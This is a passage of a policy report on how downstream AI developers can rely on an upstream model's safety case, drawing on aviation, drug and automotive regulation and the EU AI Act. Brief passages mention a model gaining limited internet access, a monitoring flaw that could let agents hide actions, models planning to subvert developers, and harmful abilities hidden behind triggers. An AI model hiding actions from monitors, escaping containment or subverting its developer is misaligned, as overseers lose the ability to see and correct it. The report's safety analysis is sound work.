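For harms that the upstream case never addressed, the downstream developer needs another baseline, such as the way people did the work before. Lee and colleagues describe a pilot system in which GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so they compared the new process with the old one on 200 synthetic tenders. The human reviewer and the AI were inconsistent in 2.8% of their assessments, compared with 3.0% for two humans. Because the comparison tests the whole process, it requires no information about how OpenAI trained the model. This method would not work for rare catastrophes, because 200 trials are too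 few to show whether a one-in-a-million event has become more likely.

A developer may also be tempted to have a language model write a short document with a standard structure. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-generated safety documents can appear coherent when no human understands the system they describe. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether those gaps matter. That person should be able to explain the argument, predict what would change it and challenge its weak points. At the security firm, for example, they should be able to say which customer requests would take the product outside the case. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for these abilities but had not yet tried them. Even so, a small firm that listed what it did not understand about the upstream model would help a reviewer decide where to look.

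### Later changes by either developer

If the security firm retrains its model every month, it could reduce testing by establishing limits for its own process. It might fine-tune ten versions on different samples of its data, test them all thoroughly, and then run a smaller test on later versions trained with the same method and kind of data. This is a smaller version of the guarantee for a family of models, and it would no longer apply once the firm added a new source of data.

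Another company that builds on the firm's model might have to share the same buffer. It would then start at 17%, with about 3 points left instead of 8. Even if its changes added nothing, it would need hundreds of tasks to show that its model is below 20%.

Upstream changes can also invalidate the firm's results. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on models that another company may update without notice, whereas aircraft software stays fixed after certification. A new version of the original model might have a hacking score of 16% instead of 12%, and fine-tuning it on the same data might add more or fewer than 5 points. If the upstream developer changed only its filters or monitoring, the hacking score might still be valid while other assumptions were not.

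The upstream case can also change while the model stays the same. If the upstream developer finds that its hacking test was too easy, it might lower the limit for modified models from 20% to 15%. The security firm's model would then be outside the case. A supplementary case should therefore name the versions of both the model and the upstream case it relies on. The firm also needs a way to learn of revisions to the upstream case.

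A developer can avoid some of this by staying on an old version. Its test results remain valid, but it may keep a weakness that the update was meant to fix. A company with the weights can decide for itself whether to stay on the old version, but an API customer can stay only while the upstream developer keeps that version running. After that, the customer has to retest quickly or suspend its product.

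## What must the upstream developer disclose and control?

The security firm in the worked example knew far more about the upstream safety case than a real customer is likely to. It knew the limits for hacking ability and refusals, and how the upstream testers had measured both. The firm could not have worked these things out by examining the model, so the upstream developer had to tell it.

### What a relying developer needs to know

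A developer that relies on the upstream developer's safety case needs its assumptions and limits stated specifically enough to check. For example, it can check whether a named filter screens every request and every answer, but not whether "appropriate filters are in place".

It also needs to know which modifications it may make. Williams and colleagues suggest that licences should list the modifications most likely to make the risk unacceptable, such as fine-tuning that would degrade safeguards. A ban worded that way would be hard to follow, because the pesticide supplier can't know in advance whether its harmless data will weaken refusals. The licence would be more useful if it allowed the fine-tuning but prohibited release until the new version had passed a refusal test.

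The licence could also state the point at which a developer is probably outside the buffer. The original developer may not know how much of the buffer earlier modifications have used, so each developer in the chain would have to pass on its own results.

Williams and colleagues recommend that upstream developers provide or suggest tests for modified models. A firm modifying a model needs the tasks, settings, scoring rules and the original model's results under the same conditions, not just the name of a public benchmark. But if the upstream developer publishes the tasks, they may end up in training data, which would make later scores less informative. It could instead keep the tasks private and run the test for its customers, if it hosts the modified model or the customer is willing to share it.

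The last requirement is a version history, with notice when anything in the safety case changes. An incident with ordinary software shows why. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool, while testing the company's defences. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the root cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it created a vulnerability, but did not release a new version at the time. Popular web software such as Node.js uses Brotli, so systems could remain exposed long after the correction was made.

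An upstream AI developer could make the same mistake. It might replace a filter, or discover that one of its tests was too easy, without realising that a customer's safety argument depended on that filter or test. It should therefore notify customers of every change to the model, safeguards, tests or safety case, including changes it considers harmless.

### What developers publish

Anthropic's system card for its September 2026 model describes the company's own configurations. A customer cannot tell from the test scores alone how much higher a modified version could score before Anthropic's safety argument would fail.

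Anthropic's Risk Reports are more useful in one respect, because the company can revisit their claims, as it did with its August report when it released the September model. A relying developer would want the same kind of update about the fine-tuned versions that customers are running.

OpenAI has published a good deal about its procedures. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released in May, explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework covers models OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. Like other safety frameworks, it is too general for a customer to use to check a particular fine-tuned version.

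OpenAI's main safety policy has also changed in a way that affects customers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised clearer guidance on how the company evaluates and discloses its safeguards. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that the new version no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, according to a Romanian news article, TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. OpenAI still fine-tuned gpt-oss later that year to look for dangerous capabilities, but if Adler is right, customers cannot assume that it has run such tests on any particular model.

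OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, during a pause in training that followed one of its models gaining limited internet access. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful results. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

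OpenAI's guidelines contain several good ideas about how to examine a safety case, which 卜 describes in the Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The case covers how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Several senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and the company prepares a plan to pause training at once if a new problem, such as a security hole, invalidates the argument.

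The dissenting report would show a downstream developer which parts of the argument its own changes are most likely to break. Customers could also have an equivalent of the pause plan, which would require them to stop using a fine-tuned model, or at least retest it, when the upstream safety case failed.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. Even a perfect safety case under them would show only that OpenAI could safely continue training. A company can train a model safely in a sealed environment and still have no good argument for letting a start-up connect it to the internet.

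OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings. The consultancy that builds a research agent would need to know whether its setting is one of them.

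Companies' terms of service are more specific, but their purpose is to set out what could get a customer's account closed. Williams and colleagues cite OpenAI terms that forbid customers to circumvent the company's safety features. A customer can comply with all such terms and still weaken its model's refusals by accident.

None of these documents would let a downstream developer meet a legal duty just by showing that its model stays within the upstream case. OpenAI's published work on gpt-oss, which examined modified versions, comes closest, but a downstream developer using it would still have to write its own argument. This fits Barrett and colleagues' conclusion about component safety cases.

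### Why developers hold information back

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A full safety case might describe training methods that competitors would like to copy. It might also explain how the filters work and which attacks nearly got past them. A list of the biology tasks the model came closest to completing would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

In a 2026 pilot review, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times reports that one vulnerability could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Publishing the method before OpenAI fixed the system would have been reckless. OpenAI later told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

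Suppose a similar hole affected the monitoring that the pesticide supplier relies on. Without revealing the method, the upstream developer could tell the supplier that the monitoring had been unreliable, for how long, and whether an independent party had confirmed the repair. The supplier could then decide whether to suspend its product.

Confidentiality can also protect a company from embarrassment, and outsiders will find it hard to tell when that is the reason for it. But most of what the security firm needed would be of little use to a competitor or an attacker. A competitor learns almost nothing from knowing that a modified model must score below 20% on a hacking test. An upstream developer that wants to keep such a figure confidential should have to explain why.

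### Sharing part of the case

The easiest solution is for the upstream developer to publish a summary of the safety case. Anyone can read it, including a hobbyist who downloads the weights anonymously. The summary can make clear, for example, whether the case covers only the hosted model, which is enough to stop the start-up from relying on filters it does not have. But it will rarely contain enough evidence for a reader to judge whether the argument is sound.

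An upstream developer could instead let customers read the full safety case under a confidentiality agreement. This suits a large company that pays for a model and has staff who can understand the case. It would not work for the makers of several hundred thousand derivatives, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

A third party could read the full case on everyone's behalf, as regulators do with confidential manufacturing information in drug master files. OpenAI is trying something similar. In November 2026 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which are to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

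The terms show how an auditor can report on confidential evidence. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo cannot publish information it learns only from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

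The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research soon complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Faisal's account, from a small news site, doesn't establish which side is right. Whichever is, a customer that relies on an audit has to know what the auditor saw, because for everything else it is relying on the upstream developer's own claims.

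An auditor also depends on employees who will speak frankly. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that unclear rules about working with outside organisations would make their former colleagues afraid to do so. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising concerns. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an audit would work better if the company put in writing what its staff may tell the auditor.

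One claim Apollo is to assess is that if the original model planned to subvert its developer, the plan would be detectable in its reasoning. Even if Apollo audits that model thoroughly, the finding might not hold for a customer's version, because fine-tuning might change how the model reasons.

For everyday use, the most practical document would be a statement of safe operating limits. The one for the security firm's model might contain the following terms:

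- The case covers version 2 of the downloadable model, with its refusals, and expires at the end of June.
- The original solved 12% of the hacking tasks. A modified model must stay below 20%, at 95% confidence.
- A modified model may comply with no more than 5% of the criminal requests in the refusal test.
- Developers may fine-tune the model on their own data and add any tool on the attached list. They may not merge it with another model or train it on unpublished software vulnerabilities.
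- Anyone who registers will receive notice of changes to these limits.

This fits on a page and reveals very little. A regulator could attach it to paperwork that developers already complete, such as the documentation form in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the page contains no evidence that 20% is a safe limit, so an auditor or regulator would have to check the limits against the full case. A firm that exceeds a limit and wants to write a supplementary case would need more information. The security firm, for example, could argue for using part of the upstream developer's reserve only because it knew what the reserve was for. The upstream developer should then explain the relevant part of its argument in confidence.

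### Which controls survive the release of the weights?

Upstream developers can also restrict what others do with their models. The table below compares the main controls that Williams and colleagues discuss, grouped by how people access the model.

| Control | Access through an API | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fine-tuning | The host can refuse a training job or cap its size | Nobody can enforce a cap |
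| Customer checks | The host can verify a customer before granting access | The developer can check the first person to download a file, but not those who receive copies |
| Monitoring | The host can screen training data and traffic, and test each fine-tuned version | The developer sees only what others choose to publish |
| Withdrawal | The host can close an account or stop running a model | Existing copies keep working |
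| Licence terms | The host can enforce them by closing the account | The developer has to find the violator and probably go to court |
| Incident reports | The host can compare reports with its own records | The developer depends on what others report |
| Testing before release | The developer can correct mistakes later | The developer can publish a correction but cannot make anyone apply it |

The controls in the middle column are useful but imperfect. A host can look for weapons-related training data and close the account of anyone who submits it, but is less likely to catch a skilled attacker who disguises the data, as Halawi and colleagues did with GPT-4. A cap on computing power, such as Williams and colleagues' example of 10% of the amount used in the original training, would also miss most fine-tuning.

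The same paper suggests that hosts should refuse customers who have already broken the rules with another model, and acknowledges that this would require a central register. Without one, a customer banned by one company could open an account with another. The register would need a way to correct mistakes, because a wrongly listed start-up could lose access to every major model.

For accidental damage, testing the model itself is a better option than searching the training data. A host can run a refusal test on every fine-tuned model before putting it into service and send the customer the results. Williams and colleagues recommend that upstream developers notify customers whose modifications appear to have increased risk. If the host tested automatically, the pesticide supplier would learn that its model's refusals had weakened before any farmer used the product.

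Reports should also go from downstream developers to the upstream developer. Williams and colleagues advise downstream developers to modify only models whose makers accept incident reports, and to promptly report any incidents involving their own versions. Ten similar reports of a strange answer from unrelated customers suggest that the upstream safety case is wrong, even if each report alone may look like a fault in one product. Only the upstream developer is in a position to notice the pattern.

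Records of model activity make these reports much more valuable. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. A company that had released the weights would have had no records of agents running on other people's machines.

An open-weight developer therefore has to do most of its work before release. Williams and colleagues consider many upstream controls impractical for open models, but think thorough testing with clear operating limits could still reduce the risk. An open model's safety case should not depend on anything that only the upstream company can operate. If the company later finds a serious error, it cannot withdraw the model, though it can withdraw its safety case and warn the developers it can reach.

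Downloadable weights are easier to rely on in one respect, because the upstream developer cannot change them unannounced. An API customer is otherwise better protected but has to trust the upstream developer not to change the model without notice.

### The costs of upstream control

Monitoring requires someone to look at customers' data. Williams and colleagues worry about companies storing conversations for long periods to prove they complied with the law. A hospital might fine-tune a model on the records of patients who never agreed to let an AI company search them. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommends tamper-proof records of what agents do during training, which would help investigators after an incident. Keeping such records of a hospital's conversations would create a permanent archive of private medical information. Testing the finished model is less intrusive than reading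 the training data and reveals more about accidental damage. It would not catch a customer who had hidden a harmful ability behind a trigger, so high-risk services may still need to screen the data.

An upstream developer that controls how others modify its model also has control over competitors that build on it. Anthropic sells a security product built on its own model, and other upstream developers may also want to enter their customers' markets. Such a company could see a rival's training data, set the limits that the rival's product must meet, and decide whether it meets them. In the regime that Williams and colleagues sketch, an upstream developer's warning that a modification could create unacceptable risk might help bring the downstream developer under regulation. The upstream developer would lose almost nothing by issuing a warning that could badly hurt its rival. The rival should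 be able to get the upstream developer's reasons in writing and appeal to the regulator.

The same limits should apply to the upstream developer's own products. Williams and colleagues describe a company that sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data the parent cannot legally use. To prevent this, they suggest holding whoever has economic authority over the work responsible for it.

Holding an upstream developer responsible for customers' modifications also gives it a reason to forbid modification, but a ban might not make anyone safer. A start-up that can't fine-tune a hosted model may download an open one instead, and lose the hosted model's filters and monitoring and the chance of a warning.

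Regulators could reduce this temptation by asking less of an upstream developer that has tested common modifications, published clear limits and passed on warnings, even if a customer later breaks the rules. They could ask more of a developer that sells fine-tuning but gives its customers no way to check the result. Such a company earns money from each modification and is usually the only one that can say how much its model can be modified before the safety case no longer holds.

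## How do other industries let one firm rely on another's safety evidence?

Aircraft modifiers, drug companies and carmakers routinely build on products that another firm has shown to be safe. Regulators and standards bodies in these industries have had decades to work out what the second firm must add. Williams and colleagues look in some of these industries for mechanisms that AI policy could borrow. The table covers the arrangements closest to the reliance proposal.

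| What the second firm does | Who holds the original evidence | What the second firm must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modifies a certified aircraft | The manufacturer and the aviation regulator | The change, and everything it affects, meets the safety rules | The regulator |
| Copies a drug | The original drug company and the drug regulator | The copy is equivalent to the original | The regulator |
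| Uses a supplier's ingredient in a drug | The supplier, which shares it only with the regulator | The supplier has authorised the reliance, and the finished drug is acceptable | The regulator, which reads both firms' evidence |
| Fits a ready-made component in a car | The component supplier | The supplier's assumptions are true of this car | The carmaker and its reviewers |
| Installs ready-made railway equipment | The equipment supplier | It meets the supplier's conditions or has passed them to the operator | An independent assessor |
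| Sells a medical device similar to an earlier one | Possibly nobody | The new device is substantially equivalent to the earlier one | The regulator |

### Modifying a certified aircraft

Before airlines can use an aircraft, its manufacturer needs a type certificate, which confirms that the design meets the safety rules. Another company that wants to make a major change to the design, such as adding winglets to save fuel, must apply for a supplemental type certificate. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, the new certificate approves "not only the modification but also how that modification affects the original design".

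A supplemental type certificate consists of the original type certificate and the approval of the change, according to eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, part of the US government's online edition of federal regulations. The modifier therefore does not have to certify the whole aircraft again. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, the modifier must show that the change and the areas it affects comply. The FAA also checks this itself. The steps in the FAA's *Field Approvals & Supplemental Type Certificates (STCs)* include ground and flight tests by the applicant, followed by inspections and official test flights by the FAA.

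Under FAA rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The rules date from 1964, but the FAA was still drafting advice on how to classify changes in 2009. AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010) reports that an association of parts makers complained that the draft created more uncertainty than it removed. The classification also depends on the modifier's honesty, since a manufacturer that changes its own design must classify the change itself, according to the FAA.

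Two details of these rules would be useful for AI. First, a major change automatically counts as significant if "the assumptions used for certification" no longer hold, which is similar to checking whether a modified model is still within its safety case. A significant change must generally meet current safety rules, while a less significant one may only have to meet older rules. Second, the FAA considers each change together with all previous relevant changes to the design. Doing the same for AI would prevent the earlier problem of three firms each adding 1.4 units of risk to the previous version.

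The aircraft manufacturer does not have to endorse the change. FLYING's *What to Know About Supplemental Type Certificates* says that a certificate does not imply the manufacturer's recognition or authorisation, and that owners may face warranty disputes. A similar arrangement for AI would protect a downstream developer whose upstream supplier is also its competitor, but the developer would need enough information to make its own safety argument.

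An approval process can still miss how a change affects the rest of the aircraft. In 1998, Swissair Flight 111 crashed off Canada after an in-flight fire, killing all 229 people on board. A contractor had installed an entertainment system under a supplemental type certificate. Canadian investigators found signs of an electrical arc on one of the system's cables, near where the fire probably began, but could not tell whether that arc started it. They also found that the emergency switch for cutting cabin power did not turn the system off. They found no link between this flaw and the fire, but the approval process should have caught such an effect on the original design.

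The comparison with AI fails on the "areas affected", because an engineer can work out which parts of an aircraft a winglet affects and leave the others alone, but nobody can do this reliably for fine-tuning. Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals on unrelated subjects. The approach suits the consultancy that adds a search tool somewhat better, because the weights stay the same. But the FAA can inspect and fly modified aircraft only because there are few enough of them, and a regulator could not examine the many derivatives of Qwen this way. An upstream safety case is also a company's own argument, whereas a type certificate is a regulator's decision.

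### Generic drugs and later changes

A company that copies an existing drug does not repeat the original clinical trials. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence that the copy has the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength, as Williams and colleagues explain. For most tablets, the company also has to show that the body absorbs about the same amount of each version at about the same rate. If the same molecule reaches the blood in the same way, its effects should be the same too, including those that nobody measured.

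This inference can go wrong if the company tests a different version from the one it sells. The FDA approved a 300 mg generic of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL after tests of the 150 mg tablet. A later study of the 300 mg tablet showed that it did not release the drug as the original did, and in 2012 the FDA concluded that the two were not equivalent. A developer would take the same risk if it fine-tuned a small and a large model on the same data, tested the small one and released the large one.

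Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer could similarly have to show that its model meets safety benchmarks like the original's. This would work best for a quantized model, which is meant to behave exactly like the original. A fine-tuned model is meant to behave differently, and no single measurement can show that it is as safe as the original in the way that blood levels can for a drug. For example, it may refuse requests as often as the original but be much better at hacking.

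Drug law also covers changes to an approved drug, and grades them by their potential to harm its quality. Under eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, a change with substantial potential for harm, such as a new sterilisation method, needs FDA approval before the company sells the new version. If the potential is moderate, the company notifies the FDA and can usually start selling after 30 days unless the FDA objects. If it is minimal, the company describes the change in its next annual report. The company must assess the effects of any manufacturing change, even a minimal one, before it distributes the drug.

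A company can also ask the FDA to approve a protocol in advance for a specified type of manufacturing change. The protocol states which tests the company will run and what results would show that the change did no harm. If the FDA approves it, the company may be able to report later changes of that type under a less demanding category. A similar arrangement would suit the security firm that retrains its model every month, because a regulator could approve the firm's method and pass mark once instead of examining every version.

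The grades themselves are harder to copy because they assume that a company can predict roughly how much a change matters from the kind of change it is. One minor change on the list is removing an ingredient "intended to affect only the color", and a chemist can be fairly confident that such an ingredient does little else. Fine-tuning is less predictable, so an AI regulator would have to depend more on tests of the modified model. The drug rules also apply to the company that holds the approval, which knows its own product far better than a downstream developer knows another company's model.

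### Evidence that only the regulator sees

A drug company may buy an ingredient from a supplier that wants to keep its manufacturing process secret. The supplier can describe the process in a drug master file, which it submits to the FDA without showing it to the customer. It then signs a letter authorising the customer to rely on the file. The customer submits this letter with its own application, and the FDA reads the file as part of its review. In *Letters of Authorization* (Johnson, 2026), an FDA supervisor says that the agency does no review without a letter.

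The FDA assesses the contents of a drug master file only when somebody's application depends on them, and its *Drug Master Files (DMFs)* explains that the agency neither approves nor disapproves the file itself. This matters because the same evidence may be good enough for one product but not for another. An upstream safety case could likewise be adequate for a chatbot that answers farmers' questions but not for an agent that plans laboratory work. The FDA publishes a list of certain files that have passed a completeness check, but its *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* warns that this check does not replace the full scientific review.

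The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the supplier to keep a list of everyone who may rely on the file and what information each may use. If the supplier adds, changes or deletes any information, it must notify in writing everyone authorised to rely on that information. FindLaw gives the same wording in its January 2025 text. A law could give AI customers the same right to notice of changes in an upstream safety case.

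Johnson gives an invented example of why the letter has to be specific. A supplier makes an ingredient at two factories, and its customer buys only from the first. Unless the letter is limited to part of the file, the FDA assumes that the customer relies on all of it, so the FDA refuses the customer's application because it has never inspected the second factory. The supplier has to write a new letter that names only the first factory. In AI, a letter for the start-up that downloads the weights would cover the evidence about the model's abilities and leave out the evidence about filters on the upstream company's servers. A flaw in those filters would then not count against the start-up, but the start-up also could not claim credit for them.

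If the whole file were secret, the customer couldn't judge its own product. Wikipedia's *Drug Master File* describes splitting the file into an open part, with everything the customer needs to assess quality, and a restricted part about manufacturing that only the authorities see. In an AI master file, the one-page statement of safe operating limits could be the open part and the full safety case the restricted part.

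Regulatory access does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. In 2018, companies in many countries recalled versions of the blood pressure drug valsartan after a probable carcinogen was found in an ingredient from the Chinese supplier Zhejiang Huahai. Huahai had changed its process years earlier, and the FDA later faulted it for not properly assessing which impurities the change could produce. Huahai's customers had been testing the ingredient, but the usual tests did not cover that impurity.

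Master files are probably the most promising of these arrangements for large companies that use a hosted model, because they let a customer rely on confidential evidence without trusting the supplier blindly. They would be much harder to apply to open weights, because the supplier must write a letter for each customer and can't do so for someone who downloads the weights anonymously. The regulator would also need staff who can evaluate a safety case. Fine-tuning raises a further problem because it changes the model that the confidential evidence describes, whereas a drug company does not normally turn the ingredient it buys into a different molecule.

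### Components that come with conditions

A supplier that makes a microcontroller for cars may not know which cars will contain it. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, allows the supplier to develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down what it assumes about the future car, for example that a separate circuit will monitor the chip and switch the system to a safe state within a certain time. It designs the chip to be safe under those assumptions and gives them to the carmaker with the product.

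The carmaker must check that every assumption holds for its own design. If its monitoring circuit is too slow, it can redesign the circuit, ask the supplier to change the chip, or show that the difference does not matter. Reviewers then examine the work, and the standard requires them to be more independent where a failure could do more harm. This is an industrial version of the assume-guarantee reasoning that the ferry engineers used.

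Railway suppliers do something similar with safety-related application conditions. Under the European signalling standard EN 50129, a supplier's safety case includes the conditions under which its equipment is safe, such as the temperatures it can tolerate and how often somebody must inspect it. The company that builds the equipment into a signalling system must show how it meets each condition. If it cannot meet one itself, such as an inspection every six months, it must pass that condition on to the railway operator. A safety case for a chatbot could assign conditions in the same way. The upstream developer might require somebody to check customers' identities, and the pesticide supplier could hand that job to the shop that sells its subscriptions, if the shop agreed.

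The method fails when nobody checks an old assumption against a new use. In 1996, for example, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its guidance software could not handle the rocket's horizontal speed. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4 without modifying it, and Ariane 4's flight path never produced such high values.

AI developers can copy the lists of conditions more easily than they can copy the components. A chip's specification defines what the chip should do for every permitted input, so the supplier can test the chip against it. A language model has no such specification, and its developer cannot be sure which conditions belong on the list. Fine-tuning a model is also roughly like rewiring the inside of a chip, which carmakers don't do.

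### Supply chains with many small firms

Food and chemical regulators are more used to dealing with large numbers of businesses. Williams and colleagues describe three duties that do not require much expertise from the firms downstream:

- EU suppliers of certain chemicals that people could turn into explosives must verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose, and report suspicious transactions.
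- US manufacturers of food additives must give directions that keep food producers within the limits for safe use.
- EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied a product to them and whom they supplied it to.

Food producers rely on somebody else's safety evidence without reading it. A bakery only needs to measure out the permitted amount of a preservative, not understand its toxicology. It must also be able to trace its goods one step back to suppliers and one step forward to customers, and in the simplest case keeping receipts is enough. Williams and colleagues suggest that downstream developers could keep similar records of the model they started from and how they changed it. Someone who fine-tunes an Unsloth build of Qwen would then record Unsloth as the source, and Unsloth would record Alibaba.

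But a maximum dose works for a preservative because its effects depend on the amount. Fine-tuning has no equivalent limit, since even a small amount can weaken refusals. Checking buyers is also less effective, because a customer can pass on copies of a model and still keep it. Tracing a dangerous model would identify many of the developers who need a warning, but nobody could recall the copies the way shops can take contaminated food off the shelves.

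### Medical devices and chains of similarity

In the US, companies can sell many medical devices after convincing the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This process is called 510(k), after a section of the law. Congress introduced it in 1976 as a stopgap, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The FDA was still using it 35 years later, when it asked the Institute to review it.

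The Institute of Medicine found that nobody had systematically assessed whether the individual devices on sale before 1976 were safe and effective, though every later comparison leads back to those devices. A company could show that its device was as safe as the previous one, which was as safe as the one before that, without anyone having established that the first was safe. The committee therefore concluded that clearance was not a finding that a device was safe or effective.

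The FDA also readily accepted new technology through this process. About 15% of the relevant applications decided in the 2005 to 2007 fiscal years involved devices with new technological characteristics, and the FDA found about 99.5% of these substantially equivalent. Since 1990, the agency had been able to ask for clinical evidence when a technological difference might make a device less safe. But the process was generally faster and cheaper than full approval, with fewer requirements after a device went on sale, so companies had good reason to present a new device as a variation on an old one.

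This does not show that the devices were dangerous. The committee said that it did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and that long clinical use gave some confidence in the older devices. It also distrusted recall figures as a measure of safety. It complained that the available information did not justify high confidence either way. It recommended replacing the process because, even with improvements, comparing a device with any previously cleared device would not evaluate its safety.

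A downstream developer that relies on similarity could create the same kind of chain. Showing that a fine-tuned version is no worse than the original establishes very little if the original never had a safety case. Where a safety case exists, developers should compare each later version with it. The proposal to stay within an upstream safety case is better than 510(k) here because it starts from an argument that the original is safe, provided that someone competent has examined that argument.

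Comparison is easier for AI than for medical devices in one respect, because a downstream developer with the weights can run the same tests on the original and the modified model, whereas a device company may have to compare its product with a competitor's. But a device company has to state what its product is for, so a comparison of two hip implants can focus on how well they work as hip replacements. General-purpose models have many more uses, so a comparison of two of them can easily leave out the ability that has changed.

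### The Nimrod safety case

Comparison with a trusted original is also risky when people trust the original mainly because it has not failed yet. On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry (*The Nimrod Review*, 2009), attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto an exposed hot pipe (*Zen and Safety Cases*, 2017).

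The inquiry found that companies had introduced design flaws at three stages, two of which were later modifications to the aircraft. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a copy of the inquiry's summary, lists them. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling system that used the hot air, and in about 1989 it added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight.

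BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team later wrote a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005 and cost more than £400,000. The inquiry found that the safety case "missed the key dangers", as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In November 2004, while they were still working on the safety case, a duct in another Nimrod ruptured, which the inquiry thought should have been a "wake up call".

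Developers could easily make the same assumption about a popular model that thousands of companies have fine-tuned without a known disaster. That record is weak evidence that the next modification is safe, and even weaker evidence that two modifications, each safe alone, are safe together. Naming an independent adviser is not enough either. A regulator that lets others rely on a safety case should check what the adviser examined, and should require the author to reopen the case after an incident like the ruptured duct.

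In other respects, the Nimrod was easier to assess than an AI model. It was one type of aircraft, a small number of companies were responsible for its design, and an engineer could inspect the places where the fuel and the hot pipe were. An interaction between two rounds of fine-tuning has no specific location to inspect, so a developer can look for it only by testing the final model, and may not even know that somebody else carried out the first round.

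## What do current laws require of those who modify a model?

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act is the closest existing law to a general duty to assess and mitigate unacceptable risk. It requires a company to evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" (as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). Systemic risks come with the most capable models and could spread widely through products built on them.

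Article 55 applies only to the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. Article 53 sets lighter duties for providers of all general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 2026, they must document the model for regulators, inform companies that build AI systems on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

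A downstream developer has these duties only if it becomes the provider of its modified model. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, recognises that someone may fine-tune a model into a new one. But the Act doesn't settle what kind of modification creates a new model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission tried to fill this gap with guidelines in July 2025.

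### The one-third threshold

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its modification leads to a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is computing power:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original model

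If the modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead: one third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ FLOP if it does not. The 10²³ figure comes from the Commission's indicator for whether a model is general-purpose.

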